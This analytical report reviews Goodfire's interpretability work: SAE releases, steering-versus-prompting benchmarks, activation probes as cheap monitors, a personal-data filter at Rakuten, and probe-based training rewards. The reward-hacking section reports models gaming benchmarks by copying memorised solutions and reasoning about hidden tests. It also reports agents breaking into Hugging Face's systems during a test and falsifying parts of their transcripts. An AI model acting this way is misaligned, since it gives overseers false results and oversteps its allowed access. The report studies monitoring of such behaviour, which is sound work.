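### The open releases

On 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after launching Ember, Goodfire published the SAEs behind it. The SAEs for R1 followed in April.

| Model | Layer | Dictionary size | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19 | Not stated on the model card | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama 3.1 Community License |
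| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 50 | At least 65,280 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama 3.3 Community License |
| DeepSeek R1, general reasoning | 37 | At least 24,187 | Goodfire's own reasoning dataset | MIT |
| DeepSeek R1, mathematics | 37 | 28,672 | OpenR1-Math | MIT |

The details of the Llama releases come from Goodfire's model cards for the 8B and 70B versions. On average, 91 features are active at once in the 8B model's SAE and 121 in the 70B model's. The 70B card doesn't give a dictionary size, but Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features, numbers them from zero and has a page for feature 65,279. The full size is therefore probably 65,536, which is eight times the length of the activation.

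Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* lists the two SAEs for R1 and their training data. It also records that the company first uploaded the wrong file for one of them and replaced it on 17 April. For the mathematics SAE, the configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* gives an activation length of 7,168 and a dictionary four times as long, with 128 features active at once. The minimum dictionary size for the general SAE comes from the highest feature number in Goodfire's examples.

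The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the R1 SAEs. Meta's licences also permit most commercial use, but with conditions. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission.

Before releasing its Llama SAEs, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the 8B SAE and 3.5% from the 70B one, counting both harmful features and "dead" ones that never became active. McGrath and colleagues argued that open SAEs for models of this kind would not meaningfully raise the risk from biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models were not capable enough.

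Goodfire said in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* that it wanted to speed up interpretability research. It also stood to gain commercially. Few outsiders could afford to train an SAE on a 70-billion-parameter model, so those who wanted one would learn to use Goodfire's, and some might later become customers or employees. Independent users also find faults that a company misses, and a small company selling an unfamiliar technique needs outsiders to check that it works.

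The drawback for Goodfire was that customers no longer needed it to steer these models. It kept some advantages, including hosting, Auto Steer and the feature labels, which the model cards directed readers to Ember to find. Those advantages did not last long. In an autumn 2025 update, Neuronpedia announced support for Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE "by popular demand". Neuronpedia generated its own labels with a cheap Google model and offered its own API.

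Direct demand looks small. In September 2026, Goodfire's page on Hugging Face, the website where it publishes its models, showed 64 recent downloads for the 8B SAE and 55 for the 70B one. These counts leave out everyone who used the features through Neuronpedia. The page listed six releases, including ones for an image model, the DNA model Evo 2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Goodfire made the gpt-oss-20b release for a hackathon in August 2025 and had published no SAE there since.

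### Steering against prompting

The most influential test of steering, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the same month as the Llama SAEs. It compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the paper, now works at Goodfire.

They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model, from the labels of Google's SAEs. For every concept, they gave the model 10 ordinary instructions and tried to make it include the concept in its answers. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one using half the instructions and measured its results on the other half. For the prompting baseline, a second language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept.

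An LLM judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is also 0, as when a fluent answer mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

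| Method | What it does | Mean score (0–2) | Win rate against SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from labelled examples | 0.543 | 81.8% |
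| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | Adds the feature's direction | 0.165 | – |

The gap between prompting and SAE steering was wider in the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Better models follow instructions more reliably, which improves prompting without any effort from the customer. Two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend, but the result is a bad sign for anyone selling steering as models improve.

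Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in text, using AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Difference in means scored 0.942, an ordinary probe 0.940, a prompted language model 0.929 and SAEs 0.695. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept, the SAE score rose to 0.917, but those features were slightly worse for steering, scoring 0.157.

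The results don't apply directly to Ember. Wu and colleagues tested Google's SAEs, not Goodfire's, and steered with one feature at a time, whereas Auto Steer could combine several. Goodfire had also found that smaller dictionaries with fewer active features were better for steering. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to machine-written labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, but Ember's labels were also machine-written. When Goodfire released its SAEs, it said it had tested steering by having Claude rate behaviours such as "talk like a pirate" and "melancholy" from 0 to 10, but it reported no score for a model simply told to talk like a pirate.

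### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs as detectors

Ember's classifiers also competed with ordinary probes. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE-based classifiers with probes at detecting harmful user requests. They reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model really uses, a classifier built from a few SAE features should ignore accidental patterns in the training data and work better on unfamiliar attacks.

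The team used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had hoped. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the SAE had lost information needed for the task.

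SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as a tendency to end in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that this gave some help to the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the same patterns. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also spot such patterns and poor-quality data.

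The team gave SAEs a lower priority partly because of this result and Wu and colleagues' steering scores. For a customer who already knows what to detect and has labelled examples, a probe is cheaper and better. Goodfire's three-feature classifier is easier to explain than a probe, which may matter to a bank's compliance department, but the market for explainable classifiers is smaller than the market for accurate ones.

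### Better features and newer comparisons

The main reply to Wu and colleagues is that they steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that activate on something in the input from features that change what the model writes, and find that few features do both well. Features are usually labelled by looking at the text that activates them, so a label is little help in predicting what will happen when a developer turns the feature up.

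Their test needs only one run of the model per feature. They list the words the feature's direction should favour, give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and turn the feature up strongly. The feature gets a high output score if those words become much more likely. One feature with a score of 0.81 favoured "hair". At a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it wrote "hair" over and over. Another feature, which activated on the word "primary", had an output score near zero. Turning it up had no useful effect at low or medium strength, and at high strength the model just repeated "school".

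Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B. Using only the features that scored at least 0.1, they raised SAE steering's score to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, from the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. The new scores are close to LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580, but still about half of prompting's.

The improvement is real but somewhat smaller than it looks. Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 before they removed any features, so some of the gain came from other differences in the set-up. The filter also discards concepts along with features. A threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of features in a sample from all layers. A researcher can leave the discarded concepts out of the average, but a customer who wants one still has no good way to steer towards it.

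Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features with the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering again came close to LoRA on several of the websites' topics but remained behind prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. Steering nearly matched prompting on whether the concept appeared in the answer, so most of the remaining gap must come from answers that were less fluent and followed the instruction less closely. Jørgensen and Hansen call this "controlled damage" and consider steering less useful in production than in research. They also point out that the comparison favors prompting, since developers train these models specifically to follow prompts. That is a fair scientific objection, but it gives customers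 no reason to choose steering when prompting is cheaper and works better.

Later work has made choosing features look harder. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour statistically are often not the best ones for steering it. Each feature also needs its own steering strength, which researchers normally find by trying many values. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict that strength from the geometry of the dictionary. Features with many close neighbours tended to need different strengths from isolated ones, but the correlation was moderate, at most 0.546 in magnitude. On Qwen3-8B, the geometry helped predict only whether a feature would respond at all. A specialist could sell this kind of tuning as a service, as Goodfire tried to with Auto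 Steer, but customers can still write a prompt instead.

In October 2026, Cai, Hu and colleagues published *RealControlBench*, which tested several steering methods on more realistic work, including tasks in which a model uses software tools over several turns. In all three models, prompting did better than every steering method at following instructions and completing the follow-up. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method was slightly better than prompting at deciding whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline (42.0% against 40.5%), so a vendor that measured only this decision could have advertised steering as better. But the same method succeeded in the follow-up only 16.25% of the time, against 24.5% for prompting.

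*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a steering method that beat every other steering method in all 12 settings tested. Prompting was still best on AxBench, where the goal is to bring up a topic. But the new method beat prompting in all three models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on tests of personality and emotion. A plausible explanation is that a model can easily follow an instruction to mention baseball, but an instruction to be truthful doesn't identify which of the model's beliefs are false.

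These results and the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested suggest that steering has a niche in changing dispositions that are hard to put into words. They offer little support for the business that Ember represented, because neither success came from choosing a labelled feature in an SAE.

The existing tests may also miss some of the harm. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. An answer with every fact wrong, like Goodfire's pirate at strength 1.4, could score well on both.

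Image models are a more natural market for feature steering, since it is hard to say in words exactly where something should go in a picture. In Paint with Ember, Goodfire grouped SAE features into broader concepts and let users apply them to an image. Nobody has published a comparison like AxBench for that tool.

### The end of Ember

Goodfire withdrew Ember before its next platform, Silico, opened to early users. The company announced in a notice dated February 2026, at the top of the 2024 research preview post, that its "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated". Goodfire gave no reason in the notice and did not mention a replacement. The directory API Evangelist describes the company as consolidating its interpretability work into Silico.

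The research on steering gave Goodfire good reason to move on from Ember, though the company may have had other reasons. It announced its Series B in the same month, and running a 70-billion-parameter model for outside users is expensive. Ember also aged quickly because an SAE fits only one layer of one model. Whenever a better model comes out, the supplier has to train a new dictionary, label it and find the right steering strengths again. By February 2026, Ember's best-known model was more than a year old, and a developer could get better answers by sending a plain prompt to a newer one. With Silico, Goodfire switched from offering a ready-made dictionary for someone else's model to offering experiments on the customer's own.

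## Monitors that read a model's internal signals

Detection is a more promising market for Goodfire than steering, which has to compete with prompts that cost almost nothing to write. The usual way to detect unwanted behaviour is to have an LLM judge read everything the model writes, which is expensive for a busy model. An activation monitor instead uses a probe to flag unwanted behaviour from the model's internal signals while the model is in use.

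### Why a probe costs less than a judge

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, so it needs about 16 billion operations per token. The activation at any one layer contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per number, about 8,200 operations in all, or one two-millionth of the computation the model has already done. A judge model of the same size has to process the text from the beginning, which takes another 16 billion operations per token. It also has to process its own instructions and write a verdict.

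Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a comparably capable model to monitor every conversation could double the cost of running a service. The probes they built at Google DeepMind are more complex than linear probes but still cost over 10,000 times less than a language model.

Developers can also combine the two in a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, passes those with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to the judge. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a cascade could do better than the probe or the judge alone, even when the judge was weaker than the probe, presumably because the two made different mistakes.

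To compare the costs, suppose an exchange (a user's message and the model's reply) contains 2,000 tokens and a judge costs 50 cents per million tokens. A million exchanges contain 2 billion tokens, so the judge costs $1,000. The other rows apply savings that Google DeepMind and Goodfire have reported.

| Monitor | What has to run | Cost per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | A second model on every exchange | $1,000 |
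| Probe on a small separate model | The small model and the probe on every exchange | $100 |
| Cascade | The probe on every exchange and the judge on 8% of them | $80 |
| Probe on the main model's activations | Only the probe | 10 cents |

These are running costs. Someone also has to collect examples, train the probe and deal with whatever it flags.

Reported compute savings from probes often include savings from other improvements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that uses over 40 times less compute than having one language model check every exchange. A two-stage design and newer, better optimised models first cut compute 5.4-fold, and adding probes cut it a further 8-fold.

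### Whether the cheaper monitor is accurate enough

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, with the probe design the team selected and an ordinary linear probe.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Linear probe |
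|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Attacks missed, familiar format | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks missed, format absent from the probes' training | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The overall error weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. On this measure, Flash is slightly ahead of the probe, but the error bars are wide, so it is fairer to call them about level. Kramár and colleagues nonetheless describe their probe at one point as better than language models. A cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though those error bars also overlap.

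The linear probe missed nearly every attack in the unfamiliar format. A more flexible probe missed only 1.3% of these attacks after the team added the format to its training data, but this made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe came close to that miss rate without the extra data, because the team had changed how the probe combines its scores for different parts of a text. The team knew which problem it was fixing, but a customer can't redesign a probe for a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of yet. A judge has some chance of recognising such misuse because its training is broad.

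Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Even so, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on them recommends a language model over a probe for most classification tasks. The exceptions include tasks where cost matters most and tasks where the model's own words may be untrustworthy. Each of Goodfire's three main monitoring projects falls under at least one of these exceptions.

### Personal data at Rakuten

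Rakuten, one of Ember's early partners, wanted to remove personal data from users' messages before its AI agents sent them to outside model providers. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by Nguyen and colleagues, describes a filter for this that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese.

A filter that acts before a message reaches the provider can't use activations from the provider's model. Rakuten therefore runs a smaller "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, to supply them. An SAE converts the activations from layer 12 into 32,768 features. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then uses these features to classify whether each token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data.

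Goodfire trained the filter only on artificial examples, to avoid using real customers' data, and then tested it on real messages from Rakuten.

| Alternative | Accuracy of the SAE probe | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on raw activations | Better on real messages | Similar, since both use the same sidecar |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge | F1 score of 96%, against 51% | Slightly cheaper |
| GPT-5 Mini, prompted as a judge | Comparable | About 10 times cheaper |
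| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted as a judge | Comparable | About 500 times cheaper |
| DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal on exact matches, worse on partial ones | DeBERTa is considerably smaller |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of personal data that the filter finds) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). A score of 96% requires precision of at least about 92%, so at most 8% of the flags in that test were wrong. The share of harmless text that the filter removes is a different figure, which also depends on how much personal data the messages contain.

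The gap between 96% and 51% shows that Llama's activations held information a prompt failed to bring out. However, the comparison is between a trained classifier and an untrained prompt, and Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can also bring out the information. The 10- to 500-fold saving comes from using a small model, not from reusing work the main model has already done.

DeBERTa is therefore the most important comparison, and the probe was at best equally accurate. Goodfire acknowledges this and says that in some contexts a customer shouldn't choose a probe. It argues that a company with a sidecar can add more probes at almost no extra cost, without affecting the existing ones. With fine-tuning, each new rule requires either retraining the model, which may make it worse at the old rules, or running another model. This is a good reason for a company with dozens of rules to use probes,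 but a company with only one rule would probably do better with DeBERTa.

The advantage of SAEs over ordinary probes may also be specific to this project. The show notes for a February 2026 podcast with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. Goodfire's possible explanations for its better result at Rakuten include the small dictionary, the Japanese text and the large difference between artificial and real messages.

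Rakuten deployed the filter, which is stronger evidence of demand than a benchmark result. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* makes the deployment sound larger than the evidence supports. The 44 million are Rakuten's monthly users in Japan, and many of them may never use its AI agents. The customer story also reports a minimum saving of 15 times, compared with 10 in the research post.

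### Models that cheat on their tasks

Rakuten's filter detects a property of the text that a judge or a person could also find by reading. In a study published in September 2026, Goodfire tried to detect reward hacking, which may not appear in the text at all. A model reward hacks when it games its test or scoring system instead of doing the task, for example by finding the answer key.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs when it examined three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation. A model can recognise an evaluation and still do the work honestly, so a narrower definition of reward hacking might give lower rates.

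To find the internal signal, the researchers applied difference in means to simple artificial examples of code. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated the resulting direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a machine-learning system that hid information in an image so that it could cheat at a mapping task. Neither passage is code, so the direction seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure. But both describe cheating by someone else, so the signal might cause false alarms when a model is only reading about cheating or checking another model's work for it.

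The baseline was an LLM monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that such monitors missed and worked well beyond their training data, but its summary of the findings gives no figures for either claim. A monitor can always catch more by flagging more, so the comparison is fair only if both have the same false alarm rate. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, since a monitor that flagged every run would be right 50–96% of the time.

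The study is still a meaningful advance, because Goodfire used large models and long tasks, on which Google DeepMind says most interpretability techniques struggle. Model developers also have a practical reason to buy a monitor for reward hacking, since they could use it to pause a training run while a model is cheating or to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Goodfire also wants to use internal signals in training itself, but a monitor is useful without that.

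The opening example in Goodfire's announcement is weaker support for probes than it first appears. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, which says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running. OpenAI's account therefore suggests that a text monitor would have been enough in this case.

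The investigation afterwards is a better argument for monitoring a model's internal signals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relied mainly on transcripts of what the agents had written. It found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful falsifications. Henry points out that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining the model's activations. A record of the activations would have given the investigators evidence that didn't depend on the agents' own account.

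### The inside-out monitors

Goodfire's "inside-out" monitors, from October 2026, are designed to catch people using a model for hacking. According to secondary coverage, they caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions on Kimi K3 and cut the cost of monitoring roughly a thousandfold, from about $200,000 to about $185 per million exchanges. How much these figures mean depends on what Goodfire compared.

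At $200,000 per million exchanges, the judge costs 20 cents per exchange, 200 times as much as the one in the earlier illustration. The exchanges must be long, the judge expensive, or both. At $5 per million tokens, for example, 20 cents pays for a judge to read 40,000 tokens. That length is plausible for an agent that works through many steps, but customers with short conversations would probably save less.

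The saving also depends heavily on which judge the monitor is compared with. At Rakuten, switching the comparison from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5 Mini reduced the saving from 500 times to 10. If a similarly cheap judge could do this job, it would cost about $4,000 per million exchanges, and the monitor would be about 22 times cheaper instead of a thousand times.

The 93% figure accounts for missed attacks but not false alarms. Suppose that 100 in every million exchanges are malicious, and that the monitor catches 93 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Sending every alarm to the 20-cent judge would cost about $219, more than running the monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking would cost about $2,000, but the whole system would still cost about 90 times less than the judge alone.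 The monitor therefore makes economic sense even with a fairly high false-alarm rate, as long as the judge checks the alarms. The economic case would be much weaker if people had to check them.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can be much higher per session than per exchange. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent, about 5% of harmless sessions with 50 exchanges will contain at least one false alarm. For a company that blocks users automatically, these false alarms could matter more than the monitor's cost.

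Cheap monitoring may matter most where the alternative is to check only a sample. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. Even if each transcript counted as a single exchange, a judge at 20 cents per exchange would cost about $96 million, while a probe at $185 per million would cost about $89,000. Few companies would pay $96 million, so most would realistically have to choose between using a probe and checking only a small fraction of their transcripts.

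### Access, examples and other cheap signals

A business that uses GPT or Claude through an API can't put a probe on that model, because the developer keeps the weights private. It can run a sidecar, as Rakuten does, which is a separate model that reads the conversation. A sidecar can detect a phone number because the number is in the text, but it can't directly observe whether the main model is cheating. Monitors like those in the reward-hacking study therefore fit the in-house view when the model is closed.

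The need for labelled examples is another constraint. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity specialists to collect and label attacks, along with harmless questions that resemble them. Artificial examples are cheaper, and Goodfire used them both at Rakuten and to find the reward-hacking signal. But a developer can't know how well they represent real use without testing on real data, and there may be very little real data on rare and serious misuse.

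Besides LLM judges, probes compete with output confidence, a measure taken from the probabilities that a model gives to its own words. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared the two as ways to detect hallucinations. Output confidence takes almost no extra computation and did at least as well as probes in every model above 410 million parameters. The one advantage of probes was that they could raise a flag before the model had written anything, which is useful in medicine or law, where a company may prefer to block an answer before anyone sees it. The study recommends combining the two signals.

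### How easily others could copy them

The basic method gives Goodfire little protection from competitors. The reward-hacking signal came from difference in means, one of the simplest techniques in the field, which performed best in Wu and colleagues' detection test. The Rakuten post gives the sidecar model, the layer, the dictionary size and the type of classifier. Google DeepMind has published its probe designs, and Cunningham and colleagues give the formulas that Anthropic used to train its probes. A competent machine-learning engineer with suitable examples and access to a model's activations could build a first version without buying anything from Goodfire.

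Designing probes is also becoming easier to automate. Kramár and colleagues gave an ordinary probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test a program. AlphaEvolve produced a design with an overall error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the probe the researchers had selected themselves. The difference was not statistically significant.

Running a monitor on a very large model is harder. Companies serve these models with software built to return text quickly, and collecting activations without slowing it down takes specialised engineering. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, its account of doing this for a trillion-parameter model, lists other complications, including models that use different parts of their network for different tokens, reason over many steps and call outside tools. These problems are a barrier for a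 bank or a retailer, but much less of one for a frontier lab, which already controls the software that serves its models. They would probably not stop a well-funded security company for long.

Examples and testing may protect Goodfire from competitors better than the probes do. A supplier with many customers can collect difficult cases, learn which artificial examples carry over to real use, and measure false alarms across different kinds of traffic. None of this appears in a published formula. But customers may refuse to let a supplier keep their data, and Goodfire designed Rakuten's filter without access to the company's production data.

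Like an SAE, a probe has to be retrained for each new model, so a specialist gets repeat work from developers and from companies that run open-weight models. But probes cost little to run, which limits what a vendor could charge. A sidecar needs less upkeep, because customers can replace the main model without changing the sidecar or its probes.

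## Silico and the use of interpretability in training

Since February 2026, Goodfire has promoted *intentional design*, which means using interpretability to guide what a model learns in training. It sells this through Silico, a platform it opened to early users in April 2026. Steering and monitoring leave a model's weights unchanged, so the model still tends to produce bad answers, and the company running it has to adjust activations on every request or flag the answers as they appear. If training removes that tendency, the customer pays for the work once and then runs an ordinary model.

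### The argument for intentional design

McGrath made the case in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay published on the same day as the Series B announcement. It has six premises:

1. Developers train models by guess-and-check. They choose the data and the reward, train, run evaluations, change something and train again. McGrath compares this to an open-loop control system, which acts without measuring its results as it goes, like a heater on a timer.
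2. Every dataset contains lessons that nobody intended, and evaluations find them only if someone thought to test for them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives scores, makes this harder, because developers can't read the model's attempts in advance.
3. Interpretability can show which features an example would strengthen, before the model learns from it.
4. Developers who can see these lessons separately can choose among them. Ordinary training takes all of them or none.
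5. The method has to remove the reason for learning an unwanted lesson. If it only blocks the lesson, training finds another route. McGrath calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation that works out how each weight should change.
6. A language model can do the choosing by following written instructions, since nobody could review every example by hand. A sentence of feedback also carries far more information than the single score that most training relies on.

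If all six hold, developers could describe the model they want in plain language and correct it as it trains. McGrath expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, the stage when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text, because most of the model's features have formed by then.

His example is a text that does simple arithmetic in pirate speech. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire measures how far a training step would push the activations along each SAE feature:

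score = average over all tokens of f × (d · g)

Here f is the feature's strength, d is its direction and g is the push the training step gives to the activation. Suppose the text has only one token and g is (0.5, 0.4). Arithmetic has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, so it scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Pirate speech has direction (0, 1) and strength 3, so it scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The model would learn slightly more about pirate speech than about arithmetic. In Goodfire's real example, the step also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

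McGrath says that deleting the pirate part of the push, leaving (0.5, 0), doesn't work. The text is still in pirate speech, so the model still gets a lower loss by producing it, and training builds the habit somewhere else in the network. Inoculation prompting, a method other researchers developed, avoids this problem. The developer would tell the model during training to talk like a pirate. That instruction already makes pirate words likely, so changing the weights to produce them would lower the loss very little, and without the instruction the finished model should speak normally.

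The first two premises describe real problems, as emergent misalignment and the flattering ChatGPT update showed. The third is less secure because it relies on SAEs and their labels. McGrath concedes that SAEs miss much of the structure in a network, and that a tool fitted to a model may fit it less well as training changes the model. He also admits that a developer could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as collecting pairs of answers with and without pirate speech.

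The essay says that algorithms exist for selecting lessons but doesn't describe Goodfire's own. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath attributed this caution to commercial interest and a wish to be able to retreat if the methods turn out to be dangerous. The two studies below test parts of the plan, but neither selects lessons from a training step feature by feature.

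### Silico from the customer's side

Silico is for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. The customer has to give it access to the weights, and to the training data if the data needs checking. Like probes, it therefore can't be used on closed models that a business accesses through an API.

Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes two main parts. One is the "model neuroscientist", an AI agent that plans experiments on the model, runs them, returns the results and learns over time. The other is a shared workspace where the customer's team trains and debugs the model on Goodfire's infrastructure. Goodfire lists five uses:

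| Use | What the agent looks for | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining predictions | The features behind an output | Evidence of whether the model relies on real knowledge or on a quirk of the dataset |
| Health check | Signs of undertraining and information bottlenecks | A warning before performance suffers |
| Debugging | Misleading patterns that cause a failure | A specific cause to remove |
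| Improving outputs | Internal signals that accompany good results | Better sampling, search and prediction |
| Generalising | The learned structures behind a weakness | Changes to the data, training objective or architecture |

Goodfire says Silico works with all types of AI model. The company has published interpretability work on language, image, genomic and materials models, which gives the claim some basis. However, methods usually need adapting to each type.

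Goodfire's viewer for the open dataset Dolci is the best public example of what a customer sees. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, uses Dolci to train its Olmo language models. One map in the viewer groups similar training examples, and another groups related features. When a user selects a group, the viewer shows which features the training data favours or discourages there and how large the effect is. A tick or cross shows whether the effect has the same direction in both halves of the data.

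The agent matters to Goodfire's business because experts' time is expensive. When Goodfire announced its Series B, its own researchers were working with customers inside the platform. An agent that could run most of the experiments would let the company serve many more customers. But an agent can misread a feature or identify the wrong cause, and the product page has no figures on how often its explanations are right.

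### Features as rewards

Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers cheaply. Long factual answers are harder. A judge has to pick out each claim, search the web and decide whether it is true, for every attempt the model makes in training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this work with probes, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). They used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and trained it as follows:

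1. Gemma wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history, from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted the checkable claims and used web search to mark each one as supported or not.
2. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that it is false.
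3. When the second probe flags a claim, the software opens a separate context and asks the model to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
4. A further probe scores the response. The researchers trained one for retractions and another for corrections, again using Gemini's labels. Both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the model in training.
5. The software multiplies the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma gives after reading the text. The product is the reward.
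6. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely. The researchers ran it for 360 steps.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a model could collect rewards by retracting everything. The researchers therefore adjusted the rewards during training to keep the mix at about 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

The main result, a 58% fall in hallucinations, depends on keeping the probes running. The system flags doubtful claims as the model writes, generates 32 possible responses to each, and inserts the one the probes score highest into the answer.

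| Version | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without the probes | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and inserted corrections | About 31% |
| Trained model, with corrections kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Trained model, with the best of 32 corrections inserted | 58% |

Of the 58-percentage-point fall, 35 points come from how inserted corrections affect the rest of the answer. A correction stops the model from building on its mistake and seems to make it more cautious afterwards. Another 13 points come from the corrections themselves, and the last 10 from the change in the model's own behaviour. A customer who deployed only the new weights would therefore get about a sixth of the advertised improvement. Training did make the corrections better, but the study supports Goodfire's monitoring business at least as much as the idea of fixing a model once in training.

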